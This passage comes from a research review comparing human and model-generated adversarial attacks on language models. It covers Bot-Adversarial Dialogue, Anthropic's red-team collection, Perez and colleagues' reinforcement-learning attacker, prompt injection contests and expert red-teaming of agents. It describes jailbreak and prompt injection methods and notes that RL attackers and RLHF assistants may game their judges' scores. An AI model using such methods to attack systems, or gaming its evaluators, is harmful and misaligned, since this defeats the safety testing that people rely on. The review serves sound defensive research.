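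That starting score is implausibly high. Stacey and colleagues trained a larger RoBERTa on SNLI, and it scored 43%, 29% and 28% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. Even T5 XXL, which has almost 90 times as many parameters as the VAULT model, reached only 73.4% after training on Adversarial NLI's own data. On MultiNLI, however, the VAULT model's starting score was 54.7%, far below the roughly 86% that Stacey and colleagues' model scored. Something in the test data or the scoring probably differs, so the six-point gain is weak evidence about performance on human adversarial tests.

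The follow-up study, *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), added a program that groups the target model's failures by type and learns which types are most useful for training. Its reported final scores match VAULT's to the second decimal place on all three inference datasets, so they give no evidence that the new step helped. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, a larger RoBERTa reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 72% to 80% for four earlier systems. The study gives no FEVER score for the same model without the new data, so the contribution of that data is unclear.

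### Why hard examples get wrong labels

When a model labels an adversarial example, whatever makes the example hard for the target model may also mislead the labeller. For GNLI, for example, three of the researchers labelled 500 examples by hand. The machine's label matched theirs 90% of the time when all three agreed, and matched the majority 80% of the time overall. That works out to about 59% on the 146 examples where one researcher disagreed with the other two.

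As with human-written data, keeping only the examples that fool the target raises the share that are mislabelled. The figures in the following table are invented, except for the generator's 20% mislabelling rate, which is about the rate in GNLI. The table assumes that the target finds the true answer 90% of the time. Three judge models check the examples that seem to have fooled it, and an example passes only if all three agree with its label. Each judge accepts 60% of the correctly labelled examples, because these are difficult for models.

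| Stage | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Generator writes 1,000 examples | 800 | 200 |
| Target appears to fail | 80 | 180 |
| All three judges agree, if each wrongly accepts 10% of mislabelled examples independently | 17 | 0 |
| All three judges agree, if they share the generator's mistake on 10% of mislabelled examples | 17 | 18 |

Before the judges filter them, more than two-thirds of the apparent failures are labelling mistakes. Judges whose mistakes are independent remove almost all of these, but they also discard most of the real failures, probably including the hardest ones. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes as the generator, about half of the remaining examples are still mislabelled. Some shared mistakes are likely because language models train on much of the same text.

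Judges often disagreed in Kazoom and colleagues' 2025 study. One judge accepted 16,147 hypotheses, but only 9,312 remained when a second judge had to agree, and 6,438 when a third did. The two additional judges therefore rejected 60% of what the first had accepted. Accuracy on SNLI rose slightly as the set shrank, from 91.0% to 92.1%, which suggests that the benefit of cleaner labels outweighed the loss of examples. However, SNLI is an ordinary test and would not show the effect of losing the hardest examples.

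Stacey and colleagues used a cheaper check, keeping an example only if eight predictions from the same model agreed. This removes examples on which the model's answer varies, but keeps those on which it makes the same mistake every time.

The main argument for WANLI's division of labour is that human labellers are less likely to share a model's mistakes. But they can't give a single correct label to an ambiguous example, and the 80 disputed examples suggest that many of the hardest examples are ambiguous. Liu and colleagues kept such examples because they thought a model could still learn from one of several reasonable labels, and WANLI's results suggest that training still works with them included.

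## Crowdworkers and language models attacking dialogue assistants

Attempts to make a chat assistant say something offensive or harmful are harder to score than reading comprehension questions because they have no answer key. A judge has to decide whether each attack worked, and judges often disagree. The main early evidence comes from two large collections of human attacks and one experiment in which a language model did the attacking.

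### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, had crowdworkers chat with a bot and try to provoke it into an offensive reply. The worker began each conversation, which ran to about 14 messages. After each reply, the worker estimated how many people would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or at least half. Three other crowdworkers then labelled every message. A reply counted as offensive if the worker in the conversation had chosen "at least half" or if at least half of everyone who labelled it had marked it as unsafe.

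The dataset, called BAD, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. Most of the bots were versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook released in 2020. During collection, 29.4% of replies were offensive from the version without a safety filter, compared with 9.9% from a version with one. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the bots by these figures, because the workers' skill changed over time. They later trained a new filter on the attacks, and it raised BlenderBot's share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 94.4% on 180 held-out conversations.

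The workers got better at provoking a bot as a conversation went on. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15% with each message, so they were about five times as high for the bot's last reply as for its first. A bot with a 10% chance of giving an offensive first reply would have a 37% chance of giving an offensive last one. Workers also did better on later tasks, and those who did more than one had been unusually successful on their first.

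Workers told to ask open questions about sensitive topics, rather than swear, wrote fewer offensive messages and drew offensive replies more often. The new instructions doubled the odds of an offensive reply according to the attackers' own labels, but raised them by only about a fifth according to other crowdworkers' labels.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

The second collection is much larger. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on assistants built by Anthropic. Each worker wrote a short plan and then held a conversation, usually of one to four exchanges, without knowing which assistant was replying. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

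At every turn, the assistant gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the attacker twice as many chances to catch a bad reply and gave the researchers data to train a preference model, which scores replies by how harmless they are. At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They considered about 35% of their attacks successful, and the ratings clustered at both ends of the scale.

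The assistants had 2.7 billion, 13 billion or 52 billion parameters, and each size had four versions. The first was a plain language model with one sample conversation in its prompt, and the second had 14 samples of good behaviour in its prompt. The third wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high scores from the preference model.

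The study's best-known finding is that the RLHF assistants became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no such trend. This finding rests on the preference model's scores, and the workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any version. RLHF trains an assistant to raise those scores, so larger assistants may have become better at scoring well without becoming harder for people to attack. The version that chose among 16 replies was the hardest to attack by the workers' ratings, although Ganguli and colleagues think this may be because its replies tended to be evasive.

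About 50 of the workers wrote some 80% of the attacks, roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for this, but the variety of attacks still depends heavily on what those 50 people thought to try.

Some workers also used templates. One template asked for an insult, with blanks for the group to insult and the insult's first letter. With 20 entries for each blank, a worker could produce 400 attacks that all test the same weakness, and payment by the task rewards this repetition.

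A large human collection can also miss whole types of attack. Nobody asked the assistants for harmful code, although the assistants had been trained on code. Anthropic's staff informally found a successful kind of attack that does not appear in the data. Some workers asked for dangerous technical instructions, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could judge the answers' accuracy.

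### A language model as the attacker

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the whole process at DeepMind, from writing the questions to judging the replies. The target was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, given a prompt describing it as a respectful and polite assistant. The main attacker was also Gopher, without that prompt. The classifier that judged the replies was a much smaller version of Gopher, which the researchers had trained on BAD to recognise offensive messages.

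They tried four ways of producing questions:

1. **Plain prompting.** The prompt begins a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and the attacker continues it. Nothing in the prompt asks for hostile questions. The researchers collected 500,000 different questions this way, which drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%.
2. **Prompting with past successes.** The prompt now includes five questions from the first batch. A program draws them at random but favours those that worked, giving each question a weight of exp(r / 0.1), where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with r = 0.1. The success rate rose to 7.7%.
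3. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained the attacker on the successful questions from the first batch. They made only one pass through the data, to preserve variety. This version succeeded 8.7% of the time.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the fine-tuned version, the attacker writes questions and receives a reward of −log(1 − r). The reward is 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so it keeps growing as the judge becomes more certain. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version discourages the attacker from writing the same question every time. The success rate was 13.9% with the strongest penalty and 42.3% with the weakest.

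With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the attacker had settled on one hypothetical scenario that often drew a bad reply from Gopher. The 42.3% is therefore a poor measure of how many different weaknesses Gopher had, and the questions are much like the crowdworkers' insult templates.

### The machine's questions against the crowdworkers'

For comparison, Perez and colleagues put 2,598 human-written questions from BAD to the same target and used the same number from each machine method. They measured variety mainly with Self-BLEU, a measure of how closely each question's wording matches the most similar of 1,000 others. A lower score means more variety, and a score of 100 would mean that every question had an exact copy. The table also includes a smaller attacker, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher.

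| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Questions that were themselves offensive | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large attacker, plain prompting | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Large attacker, past successes | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Large attacker, fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Large attacker, reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Large attacker, reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
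| Large attacker, reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Small attacker, plain prompting | 4.3% | 4.8% | 32.5 |
| Small attacker, past successes, strongest weighting | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 |
| Crowdworkers (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

No method using the large attacker beat the crowdworkers on both difficulty and variety. The two prompting methods gave more varied questions than the crowdworkers did, but these drew fewer offensive replies. Reinforcement learning gave less varied questions that drew more offensive replies. Fine-tuning was slightly worse than the crowdworkers on both measures. Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty came closest to matching the crowdworkers. Its questions drew offensive replies slightly more often and were slightly less varied.

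The small attacker did better. When its prompts strongly favoured past successes, its questions drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human ones and were clearly more varied on Self-BLEU and three other measures. The difference in success is uncertain, because the gap of 1.7 percentage points is a little less than twice its standard error if each rate comes from 2,598 questions. Even so, this result qualifies the main one, because a much cheaper attacker at least matched the crowdworkers on difficulty and beat them on variety.

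Perez and colleagues concluded that human and machine attacks are complementary. One reason was that about 36% of the human questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% to 19.5% of the large attacker's. By the study's figures, about 24% of the offensive human questions drew an offensive reply, compared with only 5% of the inoffensive ones. One reinforcement-learning version of the attacker got offensive replies to about 10% of its inoffensive questions, so it was better than the crowdworkers at finding harmless-looking questions that drew offensive replies.

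This difference may come more from the set-up than from a lasting difference between people and machines. The small attacker's offensive share rose from 5% to 36% when the researchers used past successes with the strongest weighting. In BAD, changing the instructions was enough to make the crowdworkers less offensive.

The failures each source found also suggest that the two are complementary. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies from Gopher, 37 never appear in BAD, so the attacker exposed some behaviour that the human collection did not contain. But BAD records conversations with other bots, which may never have used those phrases however people attacked them.

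The clearest advantage of model-generated questions may be their volume. Questions from plain prompting had less than a third of the human questions' success rate but produced 18,444 apparent failures, compared with about 300 for the human set. A developer who wants examples to study or train on may care more about that total than about the rate, if the failures are real and not all alike.

### How fair the comparison was

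The human questions were at a disadvantage because their writers had been trying to fool BlenderBot and similar bots, and the researchers reused the questions as static attacks on Gopher. Every machine method except plain prompting used information about which questions had already worked on Gopher. As the filtered benchmarks showed, examples chosen against one model tend to be especially hard for that model. Crowdworkers who could see Gopher's replies would probably have done better than 11.7%.

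The attacker and the target also used the same underlying model. Perez and colleagues expected this to help, because a model may tend to generate questions about the topics on which it behaves badly, such as a person whose email address it has memorised. A developer testing its own model can use this advantage, but the result may not hold for an attacker from a different model family.

The comparison also put the human data at a disadvantage by using only the crowdworkers' opening questions, while each machine-written question was a complete attack. A BAD worker had about seven messages to provoke the bot and no reason to attack in the first. The random sample of human questions printed in the study includes two ordinary greetings, one of which asks how work was today. Most of the workers' skill would have shown in later messages, when the odds of an offensive reply were several times higher.

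In a separate experiment, Perez and colleagues had the attacker hold whole conversations with Gopher, 4,000 for each method. Offensive replies became more common as the adversarial conversations went on, and one offensive reply made another more likely. The same happened with the crowdworkers, but the study did not compare the two kinds of conversation on the same target.

The machine-generated attacks also relied on human work. The judge was trained on BAD's labels. In one version of the conversation experiment, the attacker's prompt included examples from BAD. Another test, which looked for groups of people that Gopher discussed offensively, started from 20 BAD questions. Plain prompting generated questions without using human attacks, but it still needed the judge to find the successful ones.

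The count of 2,598 human questions is puzzling. Perez and colleagues describe these as opening questions, but BAD's test portion has only 191 conversations, and 2,598 is the exact number of messages in it, from people and bots together. If the count is right, more than nine-tenths of the openings must have come from the parts of BAD meant for training and tuning classifiers. The judge's training data would then probably have included many of the same questions, with other bots' replies and the labels people gave those replies.

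### The judge as a source of error

People often disagree about whether a reply is offensive. In BAD, the labellers' agreement was 0.53, where 1 would be perfect. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate the attack's success. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Without the attacker's own rating, it rose to 0.55. The 35% self-rated success rate is therefore an imprecise measure of how often attacks succeeded.

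An automatic judge applies the same standard to every reply, but it can be consistently wrong. The classifier that Perez and colleagues used matched BAD's labels 84.5% of the time. A judge's errors, like mislabelled training examples, matter most when real failures are rare. The next table gives two invented cases, each with 500,000 replies and a judge that flags 80% of the offensive ones.

| Invented case | Truly offensive replies | Correctly flagged | Inoffensive replies wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
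|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrongly flags 3% of inoffensive replies | 5,000 | 4,000 | 14,850 | 18,850 |
| Judge wrongly flags 0.5% of inoffensive replies | 20,000 | 16,000 | 2,400 | 18,400 |

Both totals are close to the 18,444 in the experiment, but almost four-fifths of the flagged replies are false alarms in the first case and only 13% are in the second, so the total alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. Many of the replies that Perez and colleagues print are plainly insulting or threatening, so the judge was finding real failures. But one of the replies it flagged most confidently said the world would be better off if someone had killed Hitler as a baby, which many people would not call offensive. The researchers recommend that a person or another classifier check the results when false alarms are common.

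The judge was also biased by the order of speakers in its training data. In BAD, the person always speaks first, so the odd-numbered messages come from someone trying to provoke the bot. These messages were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the bots' replies. When the researchers used the judge to rate the machine attacker's opening questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. They then added "Hello" before each question to move it into second place, and the share of questions flagged fell by a factor of 3.5. The figures in the comparison table include this correction.

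Even when one judge scores both sources, the comparison may be unfair because the judge may be more accurate on one than the other. Xu and colleagues tested several filters on BAD conversations and scored them out of 100 on how well they found offensive messages. The filter trained partly on BAD scored 80.8, while the best filter trained only on other data scored 61.5. A judge trained on BAD may therefore be less reliable on replies to machine-written questions, which differ from the human ones. It could miss real failures or flag harmless replies, so it is hard to say which source its errors would favor.

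Reinforcement learning makes the judge's errors more damaging because the judge's output is also the reward. If the judge wrongly flags a certain kind of harmless reply, the attacker gets the same reward for drawing out that reply as for drawing out a real insult. Training can then teach the attacker to exploit the judge's mistakes. A rise from 14% to 42% may reflect both better attacks and more false alarms, and only having people check the replies from each version could show how much each contributed.

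Some failures are easier to judge because a simple program can detect them without interpreting the reply. Perez and colleagues also searched Gopher's 500,000 replies for runs of 13 words copied from its training data, and found them in 1,709 replies. In another test, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained text formatted like a phone number. Such checks do not establish whether the behaviour does harm, since a crisis helpline number may be useful in one conversation and out of place in another.

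### Later studies

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the experiment with small, publicly available models. GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, attacked BlenderBot, and a classifier trained partly on BAD judged whether the attacks succeeded. Plain prompting succeeded 1.7% of the time, and prompting with past successes 14.7%. Fine-tuning the attacker on questions from the second method and then using reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 68.9%. But 83% of the questions written by an attacker trained with reinforcement learning contained the same sexual term.

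The replication shows that the method works without a giant model and that the narrowing was not unique to Gopher. It included no human questions. Crowdworkers who attacked BlenderBot for BAD drew offensive replies 29.4% of the time, but that figure covers whole conversations and relies on human labels. Comparing it with 68.9% would not isolate any difference between the attackers, because length and judging also differ.

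Another approach is to plan the variety in advance. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google method in which a language model first lists dangerous activities, kinds of text and regions of the world. A program then combines items from the three lists, and the model writes a harmful request for each combination. Developers can edit the lists to suit a product. A trial for a hypothetical writing assistant with users around the world produced 3,269 requests.

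They compared the coverage of these requests with samples from older datasets by searching for keywords:

| Keywords per 100 examples | Dangerous activities | Kinds of text | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 38.4 | 14.8 | 41.0 |
| Adaptation of Perez and colleagues' method | 21.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| BAD's crowdworkers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

The differences are large, but the keywords came from the same lists that the researchers had fed into their generator. The crowdworkers were attacking general chatbots and had not been asked to mention a region or request a press release. The test therefore shows that older human data did not suit this product, but not how well people would have covered the same topics if given the same lists.

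Keyword counts can also miss many relevant requests. In a hand check of 120 AART requests, the researchers rated 92.5% as good enough for testing, and nearly all dealt with the intended activity and region, often without using the listed words. Despite the planning, the requests were unevenly spread. Five regions accounted for 53.4% of region mentions, and 13 kinds of text appeared only once each. Radharapu and colleagues expect machines to find common problems while people concentrate on rare ones and those that depend on social context. The study did not test this division of labour, because its comparison measured coverage and not whether the requests made an assistant misbehave.

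### What has changed with current assistants

The rates from 2021 to 2023 are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026. BlenderBot is obsolete, and Gopher had only a written prompt to keep it polite. Developers now train assistants extensively to handle hostile or leading questions, so an innocent question about a hypothetical situation is much less likely to draw an insult. The paid attackers' low success rate per attempt in *IH-Challenge* gives a rough sense of the difference, although they were not trying to make the model offensive.

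Language models have also become far better attackers. Most of the machine-written questions in these studies came from models that wrote a single opening line without seeing the target's reply. A current model can adapt to the target's replies during a conversation, as the BAD crowdworkers did. This removes, in principle, one of the human attackers' main advantages, and it makes the old comparison of opening questions a poor guide to which source is now better.

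Judging whether an attack succeeded has become harder in some ways. Ordinary readers can recognise insults fairly easily, but developers now also worry about dangerous technical help, where how confident or dull an answer sounds may not show whether it is useless or harmful. Anthropic's crowdworkers already had this difficulty in 2022. A fair test today would give people and attacker models the same assistant, number of attempts and chance to adapt, and qualified people would check the successes without knowing whether a person or a model produced them.

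## Competitions and expert tests against automated attackers

The closest thing to such a test for prompt injection is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which compared an automated search with the human entrants in an online competition on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. In each scenario, an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) worked on a user's task while the attacker tried to divert it. The scenarios combined several defences with several target models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The search kept a pool of its earlier attempts and used a language model to revise them based on the target's responses, so both the search and the human entrants were adaptive attackers.

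At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries to the target in each. The comparison gives people an advantage because Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, and up to about 500 people tried each one. The search result comes from a single run of one program, without restarts.

Comparing the search with one person at a time gives a much closer result. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, compared with 69% for the search, which beat the other two. That gap is about two scenarios, which could easily be luck. The three people also decided how hard to work on each scenario, while the search had the same budget for every scenario.

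People collectively needed fewer queries too, and the best participant needed as few as 50. Pooling affects this result in the same way. If the query count applies to each person separately, as it seems to, 300 people with 50 queries each could make 15,000 in total.

### How pooling and restarts raise a success rate

The formula for repeated sampling, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also applies to k people working independently. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of breaking a given scenario, and 200 people try it. The chance that they all fail is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, so the crowd would break all 29 scenarios about 99.9% of the time. It would score higher than a program that breaks 69% of the scenarios by itself, even though a typical member of the crowd working alone would break only one or two.

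Restarting the search could raise its score in the same way, but the size of the gain depends on why the search failed. The next table shows three invented cases. In each, one run breaks 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%) on average.

| Invented case | One run | Three runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search has a 69% chance in every scenario | 69% | 97% | 100% |
| It always breaks 14 scenarios, breaks 12 half the time and never breaks 3 | 69% | 84% | 90% |
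| It always breaks 20 scenarios and never breaks 9 | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The last case is unlikely because Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expected restarts to help considerably, although they did not measure the gain. Adding people to a crowd may also help more than restarting a program, because people bring different ideas, while a program may repeat the same approach.

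Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeated sampling can produce a high success rate even without an attack. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, 160 supposedly harmful requests and sampled 50 replies to each, using a setting that makes replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same requests and model, a single reply succeeded 31% of the time, and the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were not really harmful, but most of that method's apparent advantage over a single reply could have come from the extra tries.

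Their other experiments showed the same pattern as the invented table, this time in real data. Changing the sampling settings left the average success rate of a single reply at about 20% over most of the range, but it spread the successes over more requests, which raised the chance of at least one success in 49 replies.

A pooled rate is useful to a developer whose product anyone on the internet can attack, because one success by a stranger may be enough to cause harm. It is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to hire ten people or run a program for a week, who needs a comparison at equal cost, with a separate result for each person and each run.

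### The 2025 prompt injection competition

A larger competition shows how much the pooled and individual figures can differ for one model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that the company Gray Swan ran in 2025 with a $40,000 prize fund. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). *Security challenges in AI agent deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) reports a similar rate in an earlier contest, with over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents.

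To succeed in the 2025 contest, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Participants could try an attack, see the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it for a verdict. They made 67,634 submissions, and 12.8% succeeded, four times the success rate per attempt. Anyone comparing these rates with an automated attacker's has to decide whether to count the attacker's discarded drafts as attempts.

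Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks succeeded more often against agents using tools such as email or shopping software (4.8%) than against agents operating a computer through its screen (3.1%) or writing code (2.5%).

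Participants succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, which was enough to break it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The simple formula overestimates the number of scenarios broken for Opus. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance, they would have broken each scenario with a probability of 80%, or about 30 of the 37. Since they broke only 13, the successes must have been concentrated in scenarios that were easier or that attracted more effort. Extra attempts help less than the formula predicts when some scenarios are nearly impossible.

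A few people also strongly influenced the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. Four of the groups each came entirely from one person, and the largest worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A contest with 464 entrants may therefore depend on a handful of them for its most useful results, much as Anthropic's 2022 collection depended on about 50 prolific crowdworkers. Another contest of the same size could easily produce better or worse results.

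After the contest, the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks unchanged against all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken other models rarely worked on Opus, and none of those from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, did. For a developer collecting adversarial data, one successful attack on a strong model may therefore be more useful than many on a weak one, at least as a test. The organisers did not train a model on either kind.

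Many attacks also failed when replayed against the same model they had beaten. The organisers had tested each attack only once during the contest, so some may have succeeded by luck. A static replay of human attacks can therefore understate the attackers' ability, since they could have kept trying.

Some of the contest's conditions favoured the attackers. They saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers often don't. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. But attackers had only one chance to influence the agent in each conversation. The success rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often attacks succeed in everyday use, and even the comparisons are imperfect because participants chose which targets to attack.

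According to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), such contests are particularly valuable for models that already resist known static attacks. CAISI helped to analyse the contest's data. The contest had no automated entrant, so it does not show whether a program would have done better, but OpenAI later reran its scenarios with an attacker model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

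### People with and without scripts

Some contests let people either type their attacks or write a program to make them. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a public platform run by their company, Dreadnode, for practising attacks on AI systems. The records end in March 2025 and cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, the user must make a protected language model reveal a secret code, so the platform can confirm success without a human judge.

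The study's main result is that automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%. A case is all of one user's work on one challenge, and it counts as a success if the user eventually solved the challenge. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Users automated at least part of their work in 347 cases, about 5% of the total.

In 187 of those 347 cases, the user had also worked by hand, and Mulla and colleagues counted these mixed cases as automated. The success rate was 63.1% for mixed cases and 76.9% for the 160 with no manual sessions. Even in those 160, a person had chosen or written the script. The study therefore compares people who used programs with people who did not, and provides little evidence on whether a program could replace a person.

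Users also chose their own method, so the comparison mixes the effect of automation with the effect of skill. Suppose, as an invented example, that skilled users solve 75% of the challenges they try and casual users solve 45%, whether or not they use a script. If skilled users account for 80% of the automated cases and 10% of the manual ones, the automated success rate will be 69% and the manual rate 48%. These rates nearly match the real ones, even though automation has no effect in this example.

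Persistence causes the same difficulty. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Someone who types three attempts and loses interest counts as a manual failure, while few people write a script unless they are serious about solving the challenge. The researchers also used the number of requests to tell the two methods apart. Their first rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, and a classifier and two language models then helped with the rest.

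The choice of challenges does not seem to explain the whole gap, because the automated success rate was higher on 25 of the 30 challenges. But many comparisons involve very few people. On a challenge called "turtle", 75% of the automated cases succeeded, compared with 8% of the manual ones, but only about four people had used automation. To separate the effect of the method from that of the user, the researchers would have had to randomly assign users to scripts or manual work, as Kaushik and colleagues did with their question writers.

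When manual work succeeded, it was faster, with a median time from a user's first attempt to a solution of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated work. (Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, but their medians give a ratio of almost eight.) Selection probably explains much of this difference, since people have no reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes, and the cases left for automation tend to be harder.

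The advantage in speed also varied with the task. On "whatistheflag4", a challenge that the researchers describe as suited to systematic search, manual users took 3.9 minutes and automated users took 25.8. Automation was faster by a median of 12 minutes on challenges that connected the model to another system, such as a database. One example is "popcorn", for which the researchers report 82 minutes with automation and 167 manually, but this is doubtful because their results table shows no manual solutions to that challenge.

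### Language models on the same platform

Language models have since attempted Crucible challenges without a person guiding each step. *AIRTBench* (2025) compares 11 models with the platform's human users, usually with ten runs per model. On a challenge called "puppeteer1", 80% of the people and 85% of the AI runs succeeded. Only 6% of people solved "turtle", but several models did. On "extractor2", 99 of the 444 people who tried it succeeded, but no model did.

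The pooling problem arises here too. Only 22% of people succeeded on "extractor2", but with 444 people, that still left many who did what no model managed in about ten runs. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, which may be able to succeed.

The models' solutions usually took minutes, while people averaged many hours, such as 195 hours for a challenge called "fragile". These figures exaggerate the difference in speed because Crucible records the time from a user's first attempt to the successful one. That includes nights, weekends and any weeks away from the problem, whereas an agent works without breaks. A person who solves a challenge in two sittings a week apart would appear to have taken 168 hours, even if the work took only one hour.

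### Seven experts and two programs

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, September 2026) used specialists instead of open entry to test a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. The defence relies on models being less likely to follow instructions in an image. Seven experienced red teamers spent 144 hours attacking four models, for about $20,000 in total. They could see the target's replies and tool use, and they tested their attacks with the material delivered either as text or as an image. Of their 2,894 attacks, 386 worked against at least one model.

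Two programs also attacked the models. One used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write a short addition to a fixed attack, with 200 trials for each combination of model, task and goal. The other used language-model agents that wrote, tested and revised whole attacks. Three of these agents ran at once, each told to try a different strategy, which gave the program some of the benefit of restarts.

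The researchers then replayed every attack from all three sources against six models, and counted a task as broken if any attack worked. The table shows what the programs added to the experts' results on the four models the experts attacked. The experts worked on 42 combinations of a banking task and an attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues describe the combined rates as shares of 45 combinations, but the percentages for these four models fit only 42, so the table uses 42 throughout.

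| Target model | Text, experts alone | Text, experts and programs | Image, experts alone | Image, experts and programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 (97.6%) | 41 (97.6%) | 3 (7.1%) | 4 (9.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 (47.6%) | 35 (83.3%) | 9 (21.4%) | 13 (31.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 (19.0%) | 8 (19.0%) | 7 (16.7%) | 7 (16.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 (14.3%) | 6 (14.3%) | 5 (11.9%) | 5 (11.9%) |

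The programs made a large difference on GPT-5.4 mini, where their text attacks broke 15 combinations that the experts' text attacks had not. A developer who relied on the experts alone would have thought the model much safer than it was. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the experts had already broken all but one combination with text, so the programs could add at most one more.

The programs added nothing on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, the two strongest models in the table, but they never attacked either one directly. They developed their attacks against GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models, and these attacks were then replayed unchanged on the two strongest. The experts had worked on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 directly and could adapt to their responses. The 2025 contest showed that attacks that beat weaker models often fail on stronger ones, whoever wrote them, so the programs' result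 doesn't establish that only people can break strong models.

The experts' figures also pool 386 attacks by seven people on each combination, and the researchers do not report how many combinations any one expert broke. Claude Haiku 4.5's 97.6% depends on the instructions it was given. The researchers told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. With its usual instructions, it often put off unclear payments, and none of the attacks in the reported trials succeeded.

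What the experts added to the programs is harder to work out, because there is no combined figure for the two programs alone on the same tasks. On GPT-5.4 mini with text, the three sources together broke 35 combinations and the experts broke 20, so the programs broke between 15 and 35, and the experts added between 0 and 20 that the programs missed. The experts probably added a lot on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the reinforcement-learning program averaged a success rate of only 5.6% with text on a broader set of banking and office tasks. However, an average over separate attacks will always look worse than the pooled results of seven people.

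## Developers' reports of training on machine-written attacks

Developers also train models on attacks written by attacker models, and they then need to know whether the trained model resists human attackers. Reports from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic give part of the answer. They mostly compare the trained model with an older model or one without this training, not with a matching model trained on human-written attacks. These comparisons can show that machine-written attacks work as training data, but not that they work better than human-written ones.

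### Early work at Meta and OpenAI

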